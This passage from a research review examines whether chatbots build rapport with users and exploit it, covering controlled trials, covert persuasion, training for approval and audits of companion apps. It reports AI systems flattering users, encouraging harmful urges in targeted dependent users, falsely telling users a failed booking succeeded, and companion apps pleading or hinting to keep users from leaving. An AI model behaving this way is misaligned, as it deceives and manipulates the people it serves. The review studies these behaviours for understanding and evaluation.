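Even a larger trial with identical apps would not have measured the rapport effect, because nobody received the request without a week of friendship first. The 28-point gap is between a partner people trusted a great deal and one they trusted less. The week with the AI added very little if 40% of the volunteers would have installed the app for a stranger on the first day, but a lot if only 5% would have. The volunteers also filled in the trust questionnaires at the end of the week, so agreeing to the request may have raised their trust, as well as the reverse. They also knew they were in a study, so some may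 have thought the request was one of its tasks.

The trial is better evidence about trust than about compliance. An AI that people took for a human earned more emotional trust in a week than a briefly trained person did. A few volunteers had moments of doubt, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly, probably helped by hindsight. The trial doesn't show that the AI would outperform real scam workers, who have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. The ten people who dropped out, for lack of time or interest, may also have been those who enjoyed the conversations least.

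### Setting how much a model seeks a relationship

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, all participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers randomly varied how much it behaved like a friend.

The researchers controlled this behaviour from inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before it produces a reply. The team trained a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers to add to the activations at one layer. The training material consisted of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one impersonal. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The strength of the behaviour then depends on a single number, λ (lambda):

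**steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector**

The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At −1 it is cold and formal, and at 1 it is at its warmest and most social and claims to have feelings and lived experience.

The team steered the model instead of giving it written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can override instructions by asking for different behavior. When simulated users asked the AI to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, participants found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with no loss of coherence.

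The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whatever the merits of their views. A measure of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trial used. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of a friendlier AI from those of a more sycophantic one.

In the trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person a setting of λ, a topic (their emotional lives or UK policy), and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single-session or four-week group.

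The table compares people whose AI had a positive λ with people whose AI had a negative λ. All answers were on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference made by a relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Liking the AI | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
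| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Helpfulness of the AI | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |

Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at full strength. With only five settings, the true peak could be somewhat higher or lower, but an AI that claims a rich inner life evidently puts some people off. A developer that trained a model to maximize users' attachment would probably end up with something close to an ordinary friendly assistant, which might not look suspicious.

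The researchers had a language model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.27, about halfway between the unsteered model and the peak.

### Less liking, more attachment

After the first session, people found the warmer AI 11 points more engaging than the colder one. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because they had come to find the warmer AI less engaging and the colder one more so. Companies that choose between models by asking users to rate single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people enjoy a friendly AI in the long run.

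Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about two points a week across all settings, and faster with a relationship-seeking AI. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it is unclear whether their attachment had grown steadily or only became noticeable near the end.

A behavioural test gave more mixed results. After the last task, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, yet 44% chose to do it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session. But people with a warm AI were not detectably more likely to say goodbye than people with a cold one, partly because many users of the coldest model also did. Some of them may have had reasons other than affection, since about 16%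 felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Kirk's team also found that 23% of participants grew sadder about parting with the AI while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. The team estimates that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rises to one in 11 when people who discussed their emotions with a relationship-seeking AI are compared with people who discussed policy with a colder one. These are early signs at most, because the classification counts any upward or downward trend in a person's answers, however slight. The team detected no improvement in mental health or social life alongside this attachment.

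### The request nobody has reported on

The published results contain little evidence on whether these people also do more of what the AI asks. The closest measure is reliance, which combines a statement about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. The difference of 2.7 points is small and self-reported. Acting on an AI's advice may also be sensible.

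Kirk and colleagues collected much better evidence but set it aside for a separate paper. Each week, participants talked to their AI about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. In conversations about policy, the AI argued for one side, and participants rated their support for the policy before and after.

The donation task comes close to the missing experiment because it asks people randomly assigned a closer or more distant AI to give money. But giving to charity isn't a harm, and many people would be glad to have done it. Also, if the AI is still warm when it brings up the donation, a larger gift could be due to its manner at that moment rather than the relationship built over the previous weeks. Comparing donations in the first week with those in the fourth would help separate the two, because the AI's manner stays the same while the relationship gets longer.

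### Eight weeks of covert argument

A familiar chatbot could also influence users without asking for anything, by including opinions in ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app, and paid people to use it. Participants who already used another AI could transfer their preferences, so that the new assistant would have some information about them from the start.

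For the first four weeks, everyone used the same assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, the assistant argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant. At the end, people in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

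Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as one open conversation (0.36). Effects of these sizes would shift support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by about one percentage point after the covert argument and 21 points after the open conversation.

The main obstacle was that the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story and a list of suggested topics to everyone's app, but by the end 40% of the group had still never encountered the subject. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen it because it connects with everyday concerns such as jobs and money.

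Lack of exposure can't explain the whole gap, though. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If only these people changed their minds, the effect on them was:

**effect on those reached = effect on the whole group ÷ rise in the share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07**

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for covert arguments heard more than twice as many of them as the third with the fewest, but did not change their opinions noticeably more.

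The timing of the surveys may exaggerate the contrast. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, when its effect was strongest, but covert arguments could be weeks old by the final survey. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, most of an effect similar to the open conversation's had faded after several months. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect of covert arguments was about 0.10, though what people chose to talk about determined who was in this group.

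### Familiarity that everyone shared

The trial measures what covert arguments add for people who already know a chatbot. All three groups had spent the same four weeks getting used to the assistant, so comparing them cancels out any effect of familiarity. The small covert effect therefore does not prove that a trusted chatbot has little influence. A test of closeness would also need a group that heard the same arguments from an assistant it had never used.

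Some other results from the same project bear weakly on closeness. Covert argument had a larger effect on people who already trusted the assistant (0.060) than on the rest (0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid everyone to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave half of them an unduly favourable picture of it. This shifted that half's views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So an assistant that people had used for a few weeks could shift their views when the subject was certain to come up.

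In a separate test, people who had never used the platform had one conversation about basic income with one of its two underlying models. Their opinions moved by 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations, depending on the model, both larger shifts than the familiar users showed after their open conversation. An AI therefore needs no prior relationship to change opinions on this subject. The comparison is not evidence that familiarity protects anyone, because the two groups came from different sources.

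The relationship Velez and colleagues studied was also not very close. People used the assistant for errands and research, and their trust in it rose by 0.15 points, which is far from the closeness that users of companion apps describe.

Lack of opportunity would matter much less for the woman with the app, because a chatbot can ask for a favour on any evening, whereas an assistant can argue about basic income without arousing suspicion only when a suitable subject comes up. However, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to go on using it, although their trust did not measurably fall. If asking for favours has a similar effect, a chatbot would do best to ask rarely, much as romance scammers spend weeks on small talk before they mention money.

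### Five days of personal advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot that knows a lot about them. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an AI for advice about their relationships with other people. One group's AI kept nothing from one day to the next. A second group's AI received summaries of the earlier conversations. A third group's AI started with a profile of the person, which the researchers wrote from a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality.

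Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but their feelings of closeness to the AI grew by about the same amount each day in all three groups. This agrees with the trial by Kirk's team, in which memory made little difference to most outcomes, and suggests that returning every day matters more than what the AI remembers.

In the final task, participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object, and the AI made suggestions, some of them impossible. The researchers had led participants to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, so accepting an impossible suggestion seemed to put their own money at risk, though everyone received the full bonus. The groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions.

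Of these trials, this one comes closest to showing an AI leading people to act against their own interests, but it can't show whether closeness contributes. All three groups felt equally close to the AI, so one would expect them to accept the same number of bad suggestions whether or not closeness makes people compliant. People can also recognise for themselves that a suggested use for a household object is impossible, and the AI wasn't asking them to accept it as a favour.

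Participants became more willing to take the AI's advice as the days went by. They also felt closer to it and came to think it more competent and more useful. The closeness might explain their greater willingness, but so might its perceived competence or usefulness, either of which would be a good reason to listen to it.

After one session, people with a personalised AI were less willing to take its advice than people with the plain one. The AI that relied on memories had none yet, so its instructions to be personal must have been enough to cause this reluctance. By the fifth day, the group whose AI had a profile had largely caught up with the plain AI's group. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, tailored answers and a warm tone also did worse than plain ones when people first used them. If such resistance usually wears off within a week, single-session experiments will underestimate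 people's willingness to take advice from personalised chatbots.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports a single-session trial about choosing shares. Arguments tailored to people's circumstances and values moved their decisions towards the AI's recommendation, but matching the AI's style to their personality did not. The tailored arguments worked without making people like the AI more. Six weeks of conversation would give an AI plenty of material for such arguments.

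### Turning to the AI instead of a friend

A long relationship could also affect a chatbot's influence indirectly, by changing whom people ask for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or used no AI. People with the sycophantic AI still leaned towards asking friends and family rather than AI. Compared with the neutral AI, however, the sycophantic AI narrowed this gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

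Participants' sense of being understood by the AI statistically accounted for 59% of this shift, while greater certainty about their own views did not account for it. This suggests that rapport contributed to the shift, but the experiment randomized only the AI's behavior, not how understood people felt, so it cannot confirm that feeling understood was a cause. Similarly, after five days, participants in *Tailored to you* were more comfortable asking an AI for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

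Neither trial tested how users would respond to a bad recommendation. A shift away from asking friends could matter even if the AI is no more persuasive than before, because friends who hear about a strange request can object to it. In Galanter's study of religious workshops, people who joined and those who left late seemed to differ mainly in their ties outside the group.

### A relationship first, then a request

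No published trial appears to have assigned people at random to a closer or more distant relationship with a chatbot and then asked them to do something against their own interests. Each of the longer trials lacks some part of that design:

| Trial | What differed between conditions | Did closeness differ? | What people could do for the AI or accept from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 7 days | AI or human partner | Yes, people trusted the AI more | Install a harmless app |
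| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | How relationship-seeking the AI was | Yes | Give part of a bonus to charity (results not published) |
| Velez and colleagues, 4 + 8 weeks | Covert argument or none | No detectable difference in trust | Change an opinion |
| Akbulut and colleagues, 5 days | What the AI knew about the user | No | Accept suggestions that seemed to risk a bonus |

Most other long trials have measured how chatbots affect people's social lives and well-being. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for instance, researchers had people either chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Researchers could get some evidence about compliance from a design like this just by adding a harmless request on the last day.

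A trial would probably need to run longer than a week. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a one-month study of people who already had an AI companion, participants' responses to a new bot came to resemble their responses to their own companion only from the third week. If other people take as long, the volunteers who received a request after seven days were still at an early stage. The trial would also need far more than 22 people.

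The unpublished donation results could help show whether people give because they like the AI or because they are attached to it. If liking drives donations, the friendlier version should have its largest advantage in the first week and lose much of it by the fourth, as its appeal did. If attachment does, the advantage should grow over the month. If neither happens, the results would be the best evidence so far that a warm relationship adds little to a chatbot's ability to get small favours, since the study had over 2,000 people and four weeks of daily contact.

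## Tests on models alone: training for warmth and for user approval

In the trials described so far, chatbots sought rapport because researchers had instructed or steered them to. Ordinary commercial training could produce the same behaviour unintentionally. To study how this might happen, researchers have trained and tested models without human participants.

### How approval can reward warmth

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its replies. In a common version, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any reply. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring replies.

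Suppose a user writes that they missed the chatbot over the weekend. It could reply that it is a program and doesn't miss anyone, or that it missed them too. If raters find the second reply a little nicer, the reward model will give such replies higher scores, and the chatbot will produce more of them. But the raters see only a short exchange, so the score doesn't reflect whether, a month later, the user sees less of their friends or finds it hard to refuse the chatbot a favour. A company could therefore train a model to build rapport without intending to. Short exchanges also overstate the appeal of warmth, much of which faded over the month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

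Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a behaviour more common. In an idealised form, it changes the probability of each reply as follows:

**new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)**

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing always scores one point more than correcting the user. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time if β = 1 and 65% of the time if β = 2. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model much more likely to agree with false beliefs.

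To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers collected messages in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each message, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the messages. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each message and kept the one with the highest score. With more replies to choose from, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the messages where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often on the rest. Training for approval therefore makes a model more agreeable only where agreement earns a higher reward.

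The formula also applies to claims of affection, or to anything else that raters like, but the experiments covered only agreement with factual errors. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as users do when they press a thumbs-up button.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In an earlier experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training kept it from most harmful behaviour. The model talked to users played by another language model, which rated its replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings and repeated the cycle.

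In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge, such as wanting to take drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging those urges. In another setting, a chatbot's booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

Not every therapy user would realistically reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who would to 2%. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful urges in this 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice, without being told to treat them differently. This also happened when the notes did not mention gullibility.

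Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem, as the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on them than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. When the team used another model to filter out bad conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped reporting false successes but learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

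The experiment is much better evidence about training than about rapport. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the results can't show how many real people would do so. Each therapy conversation was also a single exchange, so the model identified dependent users but did not make anyone dependent. When the team tried training over up to ten steps, the process became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase noticeably. It is therefore still unknown whether a model would learn to cultivate a user over weeks.

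### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Five months later, a milder form of the problem appeared in a commercial chatbot with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

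OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with memory changes and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied heavily on short-term approval. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

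This account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own model, and OpenAI made several changes at once, so the account can't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. But it confirms that a model can please users in a trial while treating them in ways its developer considers harmful. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

### When warmth costs accuracy

A model can also become sycophantic without any ratings, by learning a warmer style. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

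The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.) The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

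| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |

A message that expressed closeness to the model did not detectably widen the gap. These models were therefore least reliable with unhappy or mistaken users, rather than with users who felt close to them. However, the closeness was expressed in only one sentence added to a question, and a model might respond differently after weeks of conversation.

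Several controls suggest that a general loss of ability does not explain the gap. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. The strongest evidence comes from three of the models that the researchers trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Instructing models to be warm had an effect similar to training them for warmth, but weaker and less consistent.

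The cause is unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models learn the two habits together from human writing. Sadness may also affect models that haven't been trained for warmth. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which studied posts from two Reddit forums, found that emotional context makes models more sycophantic.

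A warm model would most likely fail the woman with the app by endorsing one of her own bad ideas. Such sycophancy can do serious harm, but it differs from manipulation because the model follows the user's lead instead of trying to steer her. None of these models had an aim of its own to steer users toward.

### Scoring companion-like behaviour

Several benchmarks measure how readily models act as companions. Researchers send the models fixed messages or have another model play the user, and language models usually score the replies.

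*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests chatbots with 368 messages, generated from instructions based on Reddit posts about emotional ties to chatbots. In one message, a user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. The model Qwen-3 rated each reply for four traits that reinforce companionship: uncritical agreement, human-like expressions, attempts to prolong the conversation, and presenting AI as better than people. It also rated each reply for four traits that maintain boundaries, such as referring the user to friends or professionals.

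All four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship. But when users disclosed loneliness, grief or other vulnerabilities, Claude and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers manipulative design more widely. Its 660 prompts test for sycophancy, human-like self-presentation and attempts to keep users talking, as well as problems such as favouring a particular brand.

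Tests that use single messages can miss behaviour that develops over a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tracked 14 human-like behaviours with a benchmark called AnthroBench and found that most first appeared only after several turns.

Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, therefore used conversations of up to 12 turns in which a simulated user grows steadily closer to the chatbot. One such user is a recently widowed engineer of 58 who starts with small talk. Depending on the condition, the user treats the chatbot as a person, declares an emotional bond, hands over decisions to it, or does all three. A control version does none of these. Two language models scored every reply from 0 (maintains boundaries) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively reinforces the behaviour). These are the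 average scores from the main judge across all 800 conversations:

| Developer | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.14; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano: 0.39; GPT-5: 0.40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.80; Gemini 3 Flash: 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 0.82; an older fast Grok: 0.99 |

All eight models were free to use in April 2026, so newer ones may differ. The averages also don't show how some conversations ended. When the user escalated in all three ways, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models scored above 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. When one user was handing over decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast told them to "come to me first".

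The main judge and the simulated user were both Claude models, which might have favoured Anthropic. But the second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order. Its scores were closer together, with the highest 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the main judge.

Models from the same developer scored alike whatever their size, so Singh and colleagues suggested that training after the initial text-prediction stage shapes this behaviour. That is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after such training. The evidence that training for user approval makes models more agreeable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them seek relationships. Kirk's team measured a rise in relationship-seeking across 100 models, but that result doesn't show the cause either.

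*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used measures from INTIMA, AnthroBench and a sycophancy benchmark to compare eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with human supporters in a collection of emotional-support conversations. All eight models scored higher than the humans on both agreeing with the user and prolonging the conversation.

The team also found that what a user confides can still affect models' behaviour after the conversation moves on. After a simulated user had confided in the models and then returned to everyday subjects, 30 of 38 differences in the models' behaviour were still detectable four turns later. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol brought up a user's panic attacks again when the user mentioned looking for a project rubric.

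*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 chatbots with a simulated user that reveals more only when the chatbot responds well. The most common failing was offering warm words instead of real help, and models built for role-play ranked near the bottom. However, a high score also means that a chatbot is good at getting people to confide in it, which would be useful to a manipulator too.

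### No one to persuade

A simulated user's reactions can't show how a real person would respond. If a simulated user agreed to install an app, that would show only how the model playing the user behaves. In CoMPASS, the simulated user was instructed to keep growing closer to the chatbot even when it objected. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers had set them up to do so.

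Only some of this work was checked against people's reactions. For AnthroBench, a study of 1,101 people confirmed that the scored behaviours predict how human-like a model seems to users. That is evidence on whether a model's behaviour leads users to feel rapport, but not on whether they comply with a request. CoMPASS had no human raters, and its two judges led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. Kwok and colleagues don't know whether users would find it attentive or unnecessary for a model to return to an old worry.

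CoMPASS also leaves out behaviour that the chatbot initiates, and it gives its chatbots no goal that the user's affection would help them reach. A model could therefore score badly for being too affectionate without ever using that affection to get something, while a model that scored well might still use warmth to get a favour from the user. A closer test would give the model a goal, such as getting the user to install an app, and check whether it became warmer before asking.

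Even then, a model that scores higher for warmth does not necessarily influence users more. The most effusive model would score worst on a benchmark that counts every affectionate phrase, but people in the trial by Kirk's team grew more attached to a moderately warm model.

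## Chatbots in use: audits, chat logs, surveys and individual cases

Researchers have also studied the chatbots that people already use by auditing companion apps, classifying millions of conversations and surveying users. Courts and journalists have documented some extreme cases. This evidence is closer to everyday life than experiments are, but outside a few linked experiments, nobody randomly assigned these users to a warm or a cool chatbot.

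### Trying to say goodbye

Companion apps usually earn more when people use them for longer, so their makers have a reason to keep users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real chats, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

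The researchers then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a prewritten farewell. Two of the researchers checked each reply to the farewell for six tactics, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, pleading not to be abandoned, or hinting at something left to say.

| App | Farewells that got a manipulative reply |
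|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure, 37.4%, leaves out Flourish, a well-being app that the researchers included as a contrast. With Flourish included, the share is 31% of all 1,200 farewells. Only the apps' replies were real, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". The audit therefore measures the apps' propensity to manipulate users, but it can't show how users would have reacted.

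It also leaves open whether anyone designed the replies to keep people talking. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai advertises that its users create the characters. A possessive boyfriend who grabs the user's arm may be what the character's creator wanted. But the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a relationship having developed first.

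De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
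|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The often-quoted finding that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages after the hint. People stayed only about six times as long, which added less than a minute and a half. The ratios are large mainly because hardly anyone lingers after a friendly goodbye.

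Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt. Curiosity statistically explained part of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent a quick retort and left. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

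This effect doesn't depend on rapport, since people can be curious about what a stranger will say, and anger doesn't suggest fondness. Politeness also seems to have played a part, although the rating scales didn't measure it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. About 43% answered politely, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. As in the Polish street experiments, manners can influence people without any closeness.

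A further experiment came nearer to testing the effect of closeness. In it, 1,160 people chatted for either five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and some then got the hint. The hint kept people talking as effectively after five minutes as after 15. However, ten extra minutes can't create much closeness, and the hint works through curiosity, which doesn't depend on closeness. A plea not to leave might have more effect after six months of chatting, because people feel guilt mainly towards those they are close to.

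In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and judged the app. The pleading and arm-grabbing replies made them much more inclined to stop using it and to warn others. The hint had neither effect, though people rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company testing replies to find one that lengthens sessions and draws few complaints would therefore probably choose the hint.

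### What ordinary conversations contain

Chat logs can show how often a pattern appears among real users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations. The classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers focused on heavy users of voice mode, expecting speech to encourage emotional use.

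Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. A small group triggered them regularly, in some cases in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less common, but they increased for a minority. The data come from late 2024, before several of the events that made emotional reliance on ChatGPT a public issue.

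The same project shows that chat logs can mislead researchers about causes. On the platform, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in a 28-day trial that randomly assigned people to voice or text, the chatbot showed more emotional cues in text than in either of two voice versions. The difference on the platform may therefore be largely due to who chose to speak to ChatGPT and what they wanted to discuss.

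Of the 2,539 people who joined that trial, 981 finished. On average, they were less lonely at the end but spent less time with other people. Those who had used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than the rest. The researchers asked participants to use it for only five minutes a day and let them choose how much longer to spend on it, so heavy use could be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and it did not test whether participants would do a favour when asked.

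The Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. Claude models screened and rated the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

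Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had done something that went against their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

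These are rates per conversation, so they don't show how many people had such an experience. If everyone had one conversation a day, a rate of one in 1,300 could mean that each user has a severe conversation every three and a half years, or that one user in 1,300 has a severe conversation every day. The OpenAI results make it more likely that these conversations are concentrated among relatively few people, but the Anthropic team examined each conversation separately and couldn't follow users over time.

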